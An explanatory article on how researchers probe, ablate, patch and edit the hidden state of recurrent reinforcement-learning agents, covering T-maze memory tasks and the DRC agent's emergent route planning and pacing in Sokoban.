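# Plans and Goals Held in the Hidden State of Recurrent Reinforcement-Learning Agents

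## What recurrent state is and how researchers test what it holds

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. When such a network controls an agent in a game or a maze, the hidden state is the only place inside the network that can keep a fact about the current run after the agent can no longer observe it. Researchers have decoded information from these vectors such as moves the agent will make dozens of steps later and estimates of which task it faces. It is harder to tell whether any of this amounts to a goal, partly because the same few numbers often fit several descriptions equally well.

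### A policy that carries something forward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. Some actions earn a reward, which is a number that the designers attach to outcomes. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its information into an action. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes its weights.

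The current observation is enough only if it shows everything relevant, and often it does not. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the case of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A view of a door may then correspond to many locations, each of which calls for a different action. An agent in that position needs some summary of what it has already seen and done, and a recurrent policy supplies one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write it as

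h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  a(t) ~ π( · | o(t), h(t))

where o(t) is the observation at step t, h(t) the hidden state and a(t) the action. The function f updates the state, and the policy π assigns a probability to each action, from which the agent draws one. Training sets the weights inside f and π. While the agent acts, those weights do not change.

Everything that influences an action therefore comes from the weights, the observation or the hidden state, which last for different lengths of time. The weights are the same in every episode. An observation is gone after one step unless f writes something about it into h. Information in h lasts until f stops copying it forward or the program resets h to its starting value, which usually happens between episodes. In meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts to a new one through its hidden state, h is instead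 kept when the environment restarts.

An agent's goal could be held in its input, its weights or its hidden state. Some policies, written π(a | s, g), receive the goal g as an input alongside the situation s. An agent trained on only one reward may have no separate representation of it, because training can build the pursuit of that reward into the weights. If the goal were in the hidden state, the agent would acquire it during a run and lose it when the state was reset.

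Many of the agents in this literature use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning to keep anything for long, because the training signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many steps. An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, with multiplicative gates around it:

c(t) = F · c(t−1) + I · u(t),  h(t) = O · tanh(c(t))

Here u(t) is the new candidate content, and the forget gate F, input gate I and output gate O are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. A cell keeps its value exactly when F is 1 and I is 0, and loses it when F is 0. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) reports that such a network can learn to bridge lags of more than 1,000 steps. A value can stay in c for a long time while O keeps it out of h, so for anyone inspecting the network, "hidden state" has to cover both vectors. *Dive into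 Deep Learning* (2021) compares the weights to long-term memory and ordinary activations to short-term memory, with the LSTM cell as a kind of storage in between.

### Model-free and model-based agents

In reinforcement learning, a model predicts what the environment will do next. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* defines the model-free approach as "Learn a controller without learning a model", and the model-based approach as learning a model first and using it to derive a controller. MuZero, a model-based agent, runs an explicit tree search over its learned model before each move. The DRC, the convolutional recurrent network whose play of the puzzle Sokoban researchers have studied most, has no such component.

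The label "model-free" describes what an agent's designers built. It does not settle what the weights compute after training, so a plan inside such an agent is an empirical finding. Older definitions of planning presuppose an explicit model, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) could not use them in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used a less demanding definition, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

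### Plan, task belief and goal

A plan is a sequence of future actions, or of their effects, that a network represents. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan from search, in which an agent generates several candidate plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A network can therefore hold a plan without having compared it with another.

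A task belief is the agent's running estimate of which task, rules or reward it faces. In the theory of partly observed environments, a belief is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done so far, b(s) = p(s | history). This belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the best achievable return from each action depends on the history only through b, so an agent that keeps b can discard the history. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tested whether recurrent networks trained to predict returns come to encode such a belief. It estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which measures any statistical dependence between the two. During training, this rose for the variables that mattered to good control and fell for those that did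 not. The result is good evidence that reward shapes what a network keeps, but it does not show that the network applies Bayes' rule, since any adequate summary of the past would also correlate with the belief.

A goal is an outcome that the agent's choices are organised to bring about, even as its plans change. An agent that abandons the outcome as soon as its first route fails therefore had only a plan. An agent can have a goal in this sense without being a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents.

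### One bit in a corridor

One example is the T-maze, a task that researchers have used in various versions for over twenty years. An agent starts at one end of a blank corridor, where a cue indicates "left" or "right" with equal probability. The cue then vanishes, and every later square looks the same. At the far end the corridor splits, and the reward lies on the side that the cue indicated. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version with a corridor ten squares long, a reward of 4 for the correct choice and a penalty of 0.1 for the wrong one.

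The agent must carry one bit in memory. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that if there are K equally likely targets and the junction doesn't reveal the correct one, an agent whose memory can take M values chooses correctly with probability at most M/K (or 1, if M is larger than K), because each memory value can indicate only one target. With two targets and no memory, the maximum is one half. In their runs on the single corridor, a memoryless network succeeded exactly half the time, and an LSTM succeeded every time.

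The bit has no effect on behaviour for most of the walk, since the agent steps forward whichever cue it saw. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measure this difference between the information used for the current action and the information memory must hold. Their simulated robot sees which side to grasp and which slot to fill, and then waits. Waiting requires neither fact, but the robot must remember two bits until it grasps the object, one bit until it places it, and none afterwards. If the robot were shown the slot again before placing the object, it would not need to remember that bit during the wait.

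Researchers describe the bit an agent holds in the corridor of a T-maze in different ways. Lambrechts and colleagues ran T-mazes and wrote of beliefs, while Shchendrigin and colleagues write of a stored cue. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) uses a similar maze, with 280 steps of enforced waiting, and has the agent store "goal information". The bit would also count as a very short plan under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, since it gives a future action. All these descriptions predict the same behaviour in the ordinary corridor, and only a changed corridor can distinguish them. The table shows what each would predict after a "left" cue.

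| Change to the experiment | Memory of the cue | Plan: turn left | Belief: reward is on the left | Goal: reach the left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible sign shows that the reward has moved to the right | still "left" | becomes "turn right" | becomes "right" | still "left", and the agent goes there |
| A wall blocks the left turn, but a detour leads to the same place | still "left" | becomes the detour | still "left" | still "left", and the agent takes the detour |
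| The state from a "right" run replaces the agent's own | agent turns right | agent turns right | agent turns right | agent turns right |
| No cue appears at the start | nothing stored | may settle on a side anyway | even odds | may settle on a side anyway |

Swapping the state shows that the agent uses the bit, but not what kind of information the bit holds. The detour test distinguishes a plan from the other possibilities only if training included detours. Otherwise, an agent may fail because it has no experience with them. Removing the cue identifies information about the future, because a state that predicts the turn when no cue was given cannot be a memory of the cue.

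Belief and goal are the hardest pair to separate. An agent that holds the belief "the reward is on the left", and whose weights send it towards reward, takes the same walk as an agent with the goal "reach the left end". Their behaviour differs only once they learn that the reward has moved. On a strict usage, the left end counts as a goal only if the agent still heads there after learning this. On a looser usage, it was a subgoal until the agent learned of the move, just as a shop is a shopper's goal until she hears that it has closed. The stricter usage has the advantage that it lets us locate what lasts, which in this case is the tendency to seek reward, held in the weights.

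Some published mazes come close to the first row. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each new corridor shows a new cue and the old one becomes useless. Shchendrigin and colleagues add floor signs, one of which inverts the cue, so that a "left" cue means the agent should turn right. An agent can solve this by changing the stored turn when it sees the sign, or by keeping the original cue and storing separately that an inversion applies. In their hardest version of the task, linear readouts of the recurrent state recovered the original cue with 98% balanced accuracy and the inversion with 70% (chance is 50%). Shchendrigin and colleagues take the pattern across the agent's memory as a sign of the second solution. The scores alone leave room for doubt. A state that held the cue and the required turn would fully determine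 whether an inversion applied, but a linear readout could not extract this, because it depends on whether the two differ.

### Reading a state

The readouts in that experiment are probes. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a specific quantity from activations: ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are fitted and g turns the result into a prediction. In the corridor experiment, researchers would save the hidden state halfway along the corridor in a few thousand runs, label each state with the cue from its run, fit the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest.

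A probe's high score doesn't prove that the hidden state represents the target, because the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that names a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising the word. A complicated probe can also compute the target itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one remedy, called a control task, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers train the same probe on random labels and count only how much more accurate it is on the real ones.

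For agents, the more pressing worry is that the observation already contains the answer. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw observation and compared them with probes on the hidden state. The comparison is clearest in the blank corridor, where the view halfway along is the same in every run, so the baseline must score at chance. In a puzzle where the whole board is visible, a linear baseline may fail only because the answer takes several layers of computation to extract. A better score from the hidden state then shows that the network has worked something out from the board, but not whether it carried anything over from earlier steps.

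Observations can subtly leak the fact an agent is supposed to remember. When Li, Xu and colleagues deliberately let their robot's observations reveal the placement, success rose from 0.59 to 0.96 without requiring better memory. They also warn that a policy can store a fact in the agent's body. An agent that stays against the left wall all the way down a corridor can recover the fact from its position, so its hidden state may not hold it.

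Even information that is present in the hidden state may not affect what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way their Sokoban agent would next leave each square. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.3 out of 100. But when they edited the activations along the probe's direction, the agent's action changed to match in only 7.1% of cases.

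### Changing a state

An edit of that sort is an intervention: researchers alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. For a linear probe with direction p, the smallest edit that lifts its reading to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The edit strength, α, is hard to choose because Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak edits may do nothing and strong ones can destabilise the agent and make it move randomly. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret when the same information is stored in several places. The researchers edited one square of the board at a time, and they suggest that contradictory activations at other squares may explain some of the failures.

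Ablation removes content instead of replacing it. Researchers can set a group of activations to zero or to their average, or delete a single direction w from the state h by computing h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If performance drops, the agent was relying on the removed content. If performance holds up, the result shows little, because the agent may have used a second copy, as Barez and colleagues point out. Shchendrigin and colleagues cut off their agent's access to a memory store separate from its LSTM, which lowered success by 0.17 on one maze and 0.28 on another. The cue could be read from both the store and the LSTM, which may be why success didn't fall further.

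Transplanting, known in language-model research as activation patching, puts all or part of a hidden state from run A into run B. The agent then acts from π( · | o_B, h_A), so it sees the corridor from run B but remembers the one from run A. This avoids some of the trouble with α because the network itself produced the inserted state, although its combination with B's observations may be new. It also tests whether the content is enough to produce the behaviour, which ablation cannot do. Researchers can also transplant states between two agents, but the result is easy to interpret only if the agents are copies with identical weights. What the numbers in a hidden state represent depends on the weights that process them, and networks trained separately will generally use different codes. A failed transplant between such networks shows nothing unless researchers have first fitted a translation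 between their codes.

### Four questions for every case

1. Can a probe read the content from the hidden state, and do so better than from the observation alone?
2. Does the content drive behaviour, so that an edit, an ablation or a transplant changes what the agent does in the predicted way?
3. Does it outlast the evidence for it, staying in place after the cue has gone from view?
4. Does it stay fixed while plans change, as when a blocked route forces the agent to find another way to the same end?

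Researchers can use the standard corridor to answer only the first three questions. It has one route to each side and never requires the agent to change its plan, so even perfect performance doesn't answer the fourth.

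## The Sokoban agent and its use of extra thinking time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player sees the whole board at every step, so an agent doesn't need to remember a cue that has disappeared, as it does in a T-maze. Its hidden state is useful mainly for keeping the results of earlier computation. The first evidence that an agent uses it this way came from behaviour alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind built the DRC and found that it solved more levels if they made it wait before its first move.

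### The puzzle, the levels and the reward

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target square. The player moves one square at a time in four directions, and walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond is empty. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to see, such as putting a box on the nearest target when it blocks the only way to another. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it quickly on all large boards.

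Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released *boxoban levels*, a set of computer-generated puzzles that the later studies also use. Each puzzle has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge. The "unfiltered" training set has 900,000 levels. To make the medium set, the researchers trained a small version of the DRC, reset its hidden state at every step, and kept new levels that it failed ten times. These levels are therefore difficult for a network that cannot carry computation from one step to the next, and researchers used them to measure the benefit of extra steps. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a larger DRC failed ten times.

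The reward scheme comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent loses 0.1 at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The step penalty encourages speed, and the penalty for removing a box stops the agent from collecting points by pushing the same box on and off. Solving a four-box level in 30 moves, without pushing any box off a target, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Levels end after at most 120 steps.

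Guez and colleagues adopted this scheme, although their appendix gives the penalty per step as 0.01. Most later work examines a replication of their agent, trained with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave trained this replication at the research organisation FAR.AI, released it publicly, and described it in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024).

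### From image to action

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of a grid, so its output for one square depends only on that square and those around it. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses convolutions. Its hidden and cell states are stacks of grids, called channels, with one position for each square of the board. DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs them all N times for each action. DRC(3,3) has 32 channels per layer in each state, so on a 10 × 10 board it carries 3 × 2 × 32 × 100 = 19,200 numbers from step to step.

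1. **Encoder.** Two convolutional layers turn the image of the board into a 10 × 10 grid with 32 channels, i(t). Every ConvLSTM layer receives i(t) at every tick.
2. **First ConvLSTM layer.** This layer combines i(t) with its own state from the previous tick and the third layer's output from the previous tick. The feedback from the third layer lets later results influence earlier processing.
3. **Second and third layers.** Each combines i(t) with its own previous state and the new output of the layer below.
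4. **Pool-and-inject.** The network takes the average and the maximum of each output channel over the whole board, passes them through a linear map, and copies the result to every square as an extra input for the next tick.
5. **Repetition.** The three layers run twice more, with the same weights and the same image.
6. **Output head.** A layer of 256 units reads the third layer's final output. From these units the network computes a probability for each action and an estimate of the rewards still to come.

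If s is the state of all three layers and f is one tick, the whole update is

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

The ConvLSTM filters cover 3 × 3 squares, so information moves one square per layer, or nine squares per action. The encoder extends this reach by a few squares. Pool-and-inject is faster, but it delivers a summary of the board without locations. Working out a long route around walls may therefore take several steps, which is one reason to expect waiting to help. None of the extra connections is essential. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same level of performance, and removing the feedback to the first layer made final performance only slightly worse.

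Training changes the weights in proportion to (G − v) ∇ log π(a), where G is the return that followed action a and v is the network's estimate of that return. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. This rule does not require the network to predict the next board or write down a plan.

### The behavioural case for planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, arguing that an agent that plans should learn from relatively little data, cope with unfamiliar situations, and do better with more time to compute.

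After 20 million training steps, the DRC solved 80% of the unfiltered test levels, while the best of the other networks solved 25%. After a billion steps, the DRC solved 99%. An agent that looked ahead with an explicit learned model reached 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a classical planning algorithm reached 56%. The shape of the memory mattered, since an LSTM with ordinary flat vectors instead of grids reached only 74%.

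The DRC also generalised well from small training sets. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. The researchers then tested agents trained with four boxes on boards with seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. These results make it unlikely that the agent had memorised solutions.

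To test the effect of extra thinking time, the researchers replaced the agent's first actions with up to ten that had no effect, so the hidden state kept updating while the board stayed the same. Across five trained networks, each tested on 5,000 medium levels, the share of levels solved rose by about 5 percentage points. The flat LSTM did not improve, so extra updates don't help every recurrent network.

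Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their replication. Its solve rate on 50,000 medium levels rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, and more steps brought no further gain. (Later papers disagree on which experiment this 4.7-point gain belongs to. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, attach it to ten repetitions of the first image.)

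Extra thinking time helped the agent overall but hurt it on some levels. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. It found a faster solution in 19% of levels and a slower one in 5%. The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, which the researchers computed with a conventional search program.

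On larger puzzles from other collections, two to four thinking steps usually gave the full benefit. But the agent solved one level only after 128 thinking steps, and it solved another with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more. The agent never saw an unchanging board for that long in training, so the failures may reflect unfamiliar hidden states as much as any limit on its planning.

### Why waiting removes greedy early pushes

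One medium-difficulty level shows how the agent fails when it acts immediately. It first pushes box C one square to the right, then goes back to deal with box A. By then it can no longer get box B to its target. When the agent takes six thinking steps before moving, it deals with A first and solves the level.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a similar pattern in the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps. In these levels, it placed the first three boxes later than it had in its failed attempts. Across all levels, however, thinking steps made it place every box sooner, so the delay is specific to the levels it had failed by acting too hastily. The researchers also report that the fourth box arrived earlier in those levels, but this comparison is weak. A failed attempt never has all four boxes on targets at once, so it has a time for a fourth box only if another box had already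 left its target.

The likely explanation is that the agent makes some irreversible pushes before it has finished working out the level, because the network must produce an action after every three ticks. Finding a short push to a nearby target takes little computation, but discovering that this push will block a different box may require information to travel across the board and back. If the agent pushes in the meantime, it can't pull the box back. Most other early moves do less harm, since the agent can retrace its steps for a penalty of 0.1 per step. Thinking steps therefore help first with early pushes.

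Training only weakly discourages this habit. Six idle steps subtract 0.6 points from the agent's reward, while finishing a level instead of getting stuck adds at least 11 points, and perhaps 20 if a stuck agent keeps incurring the step penalty until time runs out. If we ignore discounting and any shortening of the route, waiting six steps on every level would have to raise the solve rate by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points to offset the penalty. The finished agent already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on, so it would do better to wait only on levels that require it.

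### Pacing

The replicated agent can move in four directions but has no action for waiting. It sometimes walks in circles. In one level, it went up and down the board several times before it touched a box, then solved the puzzle. When given six thinking steps at the start of the same level, it walked straight to the first box and used the same solution.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing and propose that it gives the network time to compute. They counted a cycle whenever the game returned to an earlier state, and found 13,702 cycles on the medium levels after discarding duplicates. Most began within the first five steps. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles.

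In another test they replaced each cycle of N steps with N thinking steps. In 82% of cases no new cycle began during the next N steps. In at least 60% of levels the agent then passed through the same states as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. Walking in a circle and standing still often had the same effect on later play, as one would expect if cycles are useful because they give the network time to update its hidden state. The test shows that thinking steps can take the place of cycles, but not what the network computes during either. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) go further and say that the disappearance of cycles confirms that the network uses them to form a plan.

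The researchers also used a probe to read the agent's planned box movements from its hidden state, and scored these plans against the movements that followed. On medium levels, the plan improved faster while the agent paced in cycles. Its F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step, against 0.84 at comparable times in levels without a cycle. This difference would mean less if the agent paces mainly on levels where its plan starts out poor, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

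Pacing could also be a symptom of indecision. An agent whose plan keeps changing may set off one way and turn back when the plan comes to favour another route. In a level the researchers built with two equally good routes to a single box, the agent took three steps to the right, came back, and went left. Forced thinking steps would also remove cycles of this kind, by letting the plan settle before the agent moves. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, with an F1 score of 31% compared with 13% for always answering yes. The network may therefore have no clear representation of being in a cycle, but training could still have favoured the habit.

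The benefit of forced thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the agent came to find medium levels easier and also learned when to pace, so the forced steps helped less.

### What learned heuristics could explain

A network can benefit from more computation without planning. Suppose the DRC had learned only to mark squares from which a box can never reach a target, such as corners and the squares between two corners along a wall with no target. It could find these squares by passing marks from square to square over several ticks. With more ticks, its map of these squares would become more complete, and the agent would make fewer fatal pushes. The same filters would work with seven boxes as well as with four, and the network might learn them from fairly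 few levels because they apply everywhere on the board. Such an agent could show all three properties that Guez and colleagues measured, yet hold no sequence of future moves.

The comparison with a network that has no memory is another reason for caution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network that uses only the current image at each step. It solved 26.2% of hard levels, while the DRC solved 42.8%. But when they compared versions of the two networks from different points in training that did equally well on unfiltered levels, they also did about equally well on harder levels. Recurrence improved the agent overall but gave it no special advantage on the levels where planning should matter most.

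Guez and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge the agent by its behaviour. Behaviour is a reasonable measure of ability, but it can't reveal what the hidden state holds. Bush and colleagues treated it as only a partial answer and looked inside the network. If the agent stores a plan, its state early in a level should indicate which way it will push a particular box many steps later, and changing the stored plan should change the route. If the agent stores only a map of dangerous squares, its state would indicate only which pushes it will avoid.

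## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues expected any plan the agent had to take the form of a map. A DRC's state has one position for each square of the board, and in Sokoban what happens on a square depends only on the squares around it. Such a network could represent a route by marking each square along it with a direction, without listing the turns in order. The researchers trained probes to find these directions, tracked them as the network computed, and then added their own to see whether the agent's route changed.

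They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps. The agent received each board as an 8 × 8 grid of symbols, without the outer walls, and solved 97.3% of unfiltered test levels.

### Two directions for every square

The researchers gave every square two labels. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is one of four directions, or "never" if the event won't happen again before the episode ends. The first label concerns arrival and the second departure, which fits the game because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Single-square probes did somewhat worse with labels for the agent's exit and the box's arrival.

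These labels depend on what this particular agent goes on to do, so the board alone is not enough to determine them. Bush and colleagues let the agent finish each episode and then labelled every earlier step. A probe that predicts the labels is therefore predicting the agent's own future behaviour.

The smallest probe predicts a square's label from g, the vector of activations in the 32 cell-state channels at that square. It computes a score w_k · g for each possible label k and picks the label with the highest score. Its five weight vectors contain only 160 numbers, so it can do little computation of its own. A larger probe uses the 3 × 3 patch of positions centred on the square. Bush and colleagues trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As baselines, they trained probes of the same sizes on the raw board.

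Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting it. Macro F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores of the five values, so rare directions count as much as "never". The table gives the macro F1 scores for the third layer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | Cell state, 1 × 1 | Cell state, 3 × 3 | Raw board, 1 × 1 | Raw board, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
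| Agent approach direction | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The 1 × 1 baseline never correctly identified up, down or left, because the symbol for a floor or a box doesn't indicate where the agent will go. The 3 × 3 baseline can use nearby walls and scores about twice as high. The probes on the cell state gain much less from the extra squares, which suggests that the network keeps most of its information about a square at that square's position. These probes score higher than the baselines, which shows that the network has computed a route from the board.

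Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map in a different DRC, the FAR.AI replication, on hard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probes used the hidden and cell states of all three layers, 192 numbers per square. The researchers left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. Their box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. It would be hard to make such predictions from a map of dangerous squares.

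The map doesn't show when the agent will make each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to represent which way a box will leave a square, but not that the agent will move left in seven steps. If two planned paths start near the agent, the map doesn't show which one the agent will take first. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a represented plan allows for this, because it requires only that a simple model can recover each future action from the present hidden state and the situation at that later time.

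Plans may take another form in other games. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food while ghosts chase it through a maze. They found little sign that the agent mapped out a plan for the whole episode. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps, and the decoded paths often led to a particular pill or an edible ghost. They call these results very preliminary.

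### How the map changes as the network computes

To watch the map develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks. They read the map after each tick and scored it against the agent's later behaviour. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Because the score measures only how well the map matches that behaviour, an accurate map of a failed attempt scores as highly as an accurate map of a solution. The rise does not by itself show that the plan's quality improved, although Bush and colleagues describe it that way.

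Another of their experiments shows more directly that the plans get better. They built levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor. The corridor's only entrance is also a target, with a second box beside it. The agent starts next to this second box and can immediately push it onto the entrance target, but that seals the corridor. To solve the level, it must first push this box out of the way. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen.

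The decoded maps suggest why. In the levels Bush and colleagues illustrate, the agent's planned path started at the far end of the corridor and grew back towards the entrance. When it reached the entrance square, the planned first push changed from the greedy one to the correct one. The greedy early pushes in the DRC's ordinary play probably have the same cause.

In other hand-made levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several could grow in a single tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search. Conventional planning programs also search from both ends, because finding two partial routes that meet in the middle usually takes less work than finding one long one. But their definition of planning requires the agent to evaluate its plans, which involves comparing routes as well as extending them.

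The researchers support this part of the definition mainly with pictures. In one level, the map showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the map showed two boxes going to the same target for three ticks. One of them had no other target it could reach, and at the next two ticks the other box's route switched to a different target. The researchers chose these examples and designed the levels to make the corrections easy to see, so the pictures show that such corrections happen but not how often.

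Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a mechanism that compares plans and did not find one. A probe that read the whole state explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's estimate of future reward. But when they decoded value square by square, they saw no sign that competing routes had separate values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. They also found a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, a conflict that was resolved in Bush and colleagues' examples. The evidence that the network forms plans is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them.

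The map responds to changes in the board. Bush and colleagues placed a new wall across a planned route after the first step of an episode, and in all five examples they show, the map soon contained another route for the same box. This resembles the detour test in the T-maze. The targets stay visible throughout, so the agent could find the new route without storing where the box should end up. When the researchers removed the player from some boards, routes between boxes and targets still formed. In some of these levels the routes later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

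Bush and colleagues also compared the quality of the map with the benefit of thinking time over the course of training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with a more accurate map gained more from thinking. So did copies whose map improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks. Both relationships would be expected if the agent uses the map to plan, but they come from a single training run, and many other abilities were presumably improving at the same time.

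### Adding directions to the map

To test whether the map affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weight vectors. To make the network represent value k at a given square, they added the corresponding vector to the cell state there:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers tried this in levels where the agent could choose between a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to reach an area containing all the boxes and targets. In the other, it had to push one box to a target by either route, while the other three boxes were next to their targets. The agent normally takes the short route in both sets. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting the board, which gave 200 levels of each type.

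At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares along the short route. They also added one direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made the corresponding move. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for vectors from trained probes and for random vectors of similar length.

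| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The box result at the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. For the agent's path, random vectors succeeded 27.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five probes. With a spread that wide, at least one random probe must have sent the agent the long way in more than 60% of levels. Disturbing the short path, even with a random vector, can evidently be enough to make the agent avoid it.

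Further tests support this reading. When the researchers added only directions, without the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares. Still, they had marked only the first square of the long route, and maps decoded four steps later show the rest, so the network had filled in the remaining directions itself.

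An edit's success is harder to attribute to disruption when the edit makes the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 more sealed-corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. They then added a single direction to the map, representing either the agent walking into the corridor or the nearby box moving aside. Either edit could lead the agent to solve levels that it otherwise failed, as if it had been given time to think. At the second layer, the agent's direction worked well and the box's direction did no better than random vectors, but at the third layer the box's direction worked much better than the agent's. The researchers infer that the network detects conflicts between planned routes at the second layer or just after it.

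### A stricter test on hard levels

In these hand-made levels, a good alternative was always available. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect their agent at arbitrary moments in hard levels, where most alternatives are bad. Adding a probe's vector was not enough there, so they used the edit that raises a probe's reading to a chosen level and also reduced the scores of the other values to zero. They then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The table shows the results, including F1, in percent.

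| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average covers about 24,000 edits, including ones that would push a box somewhere useless. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall it later had to move away from. They therefore added a best-case measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing such a deadlock.

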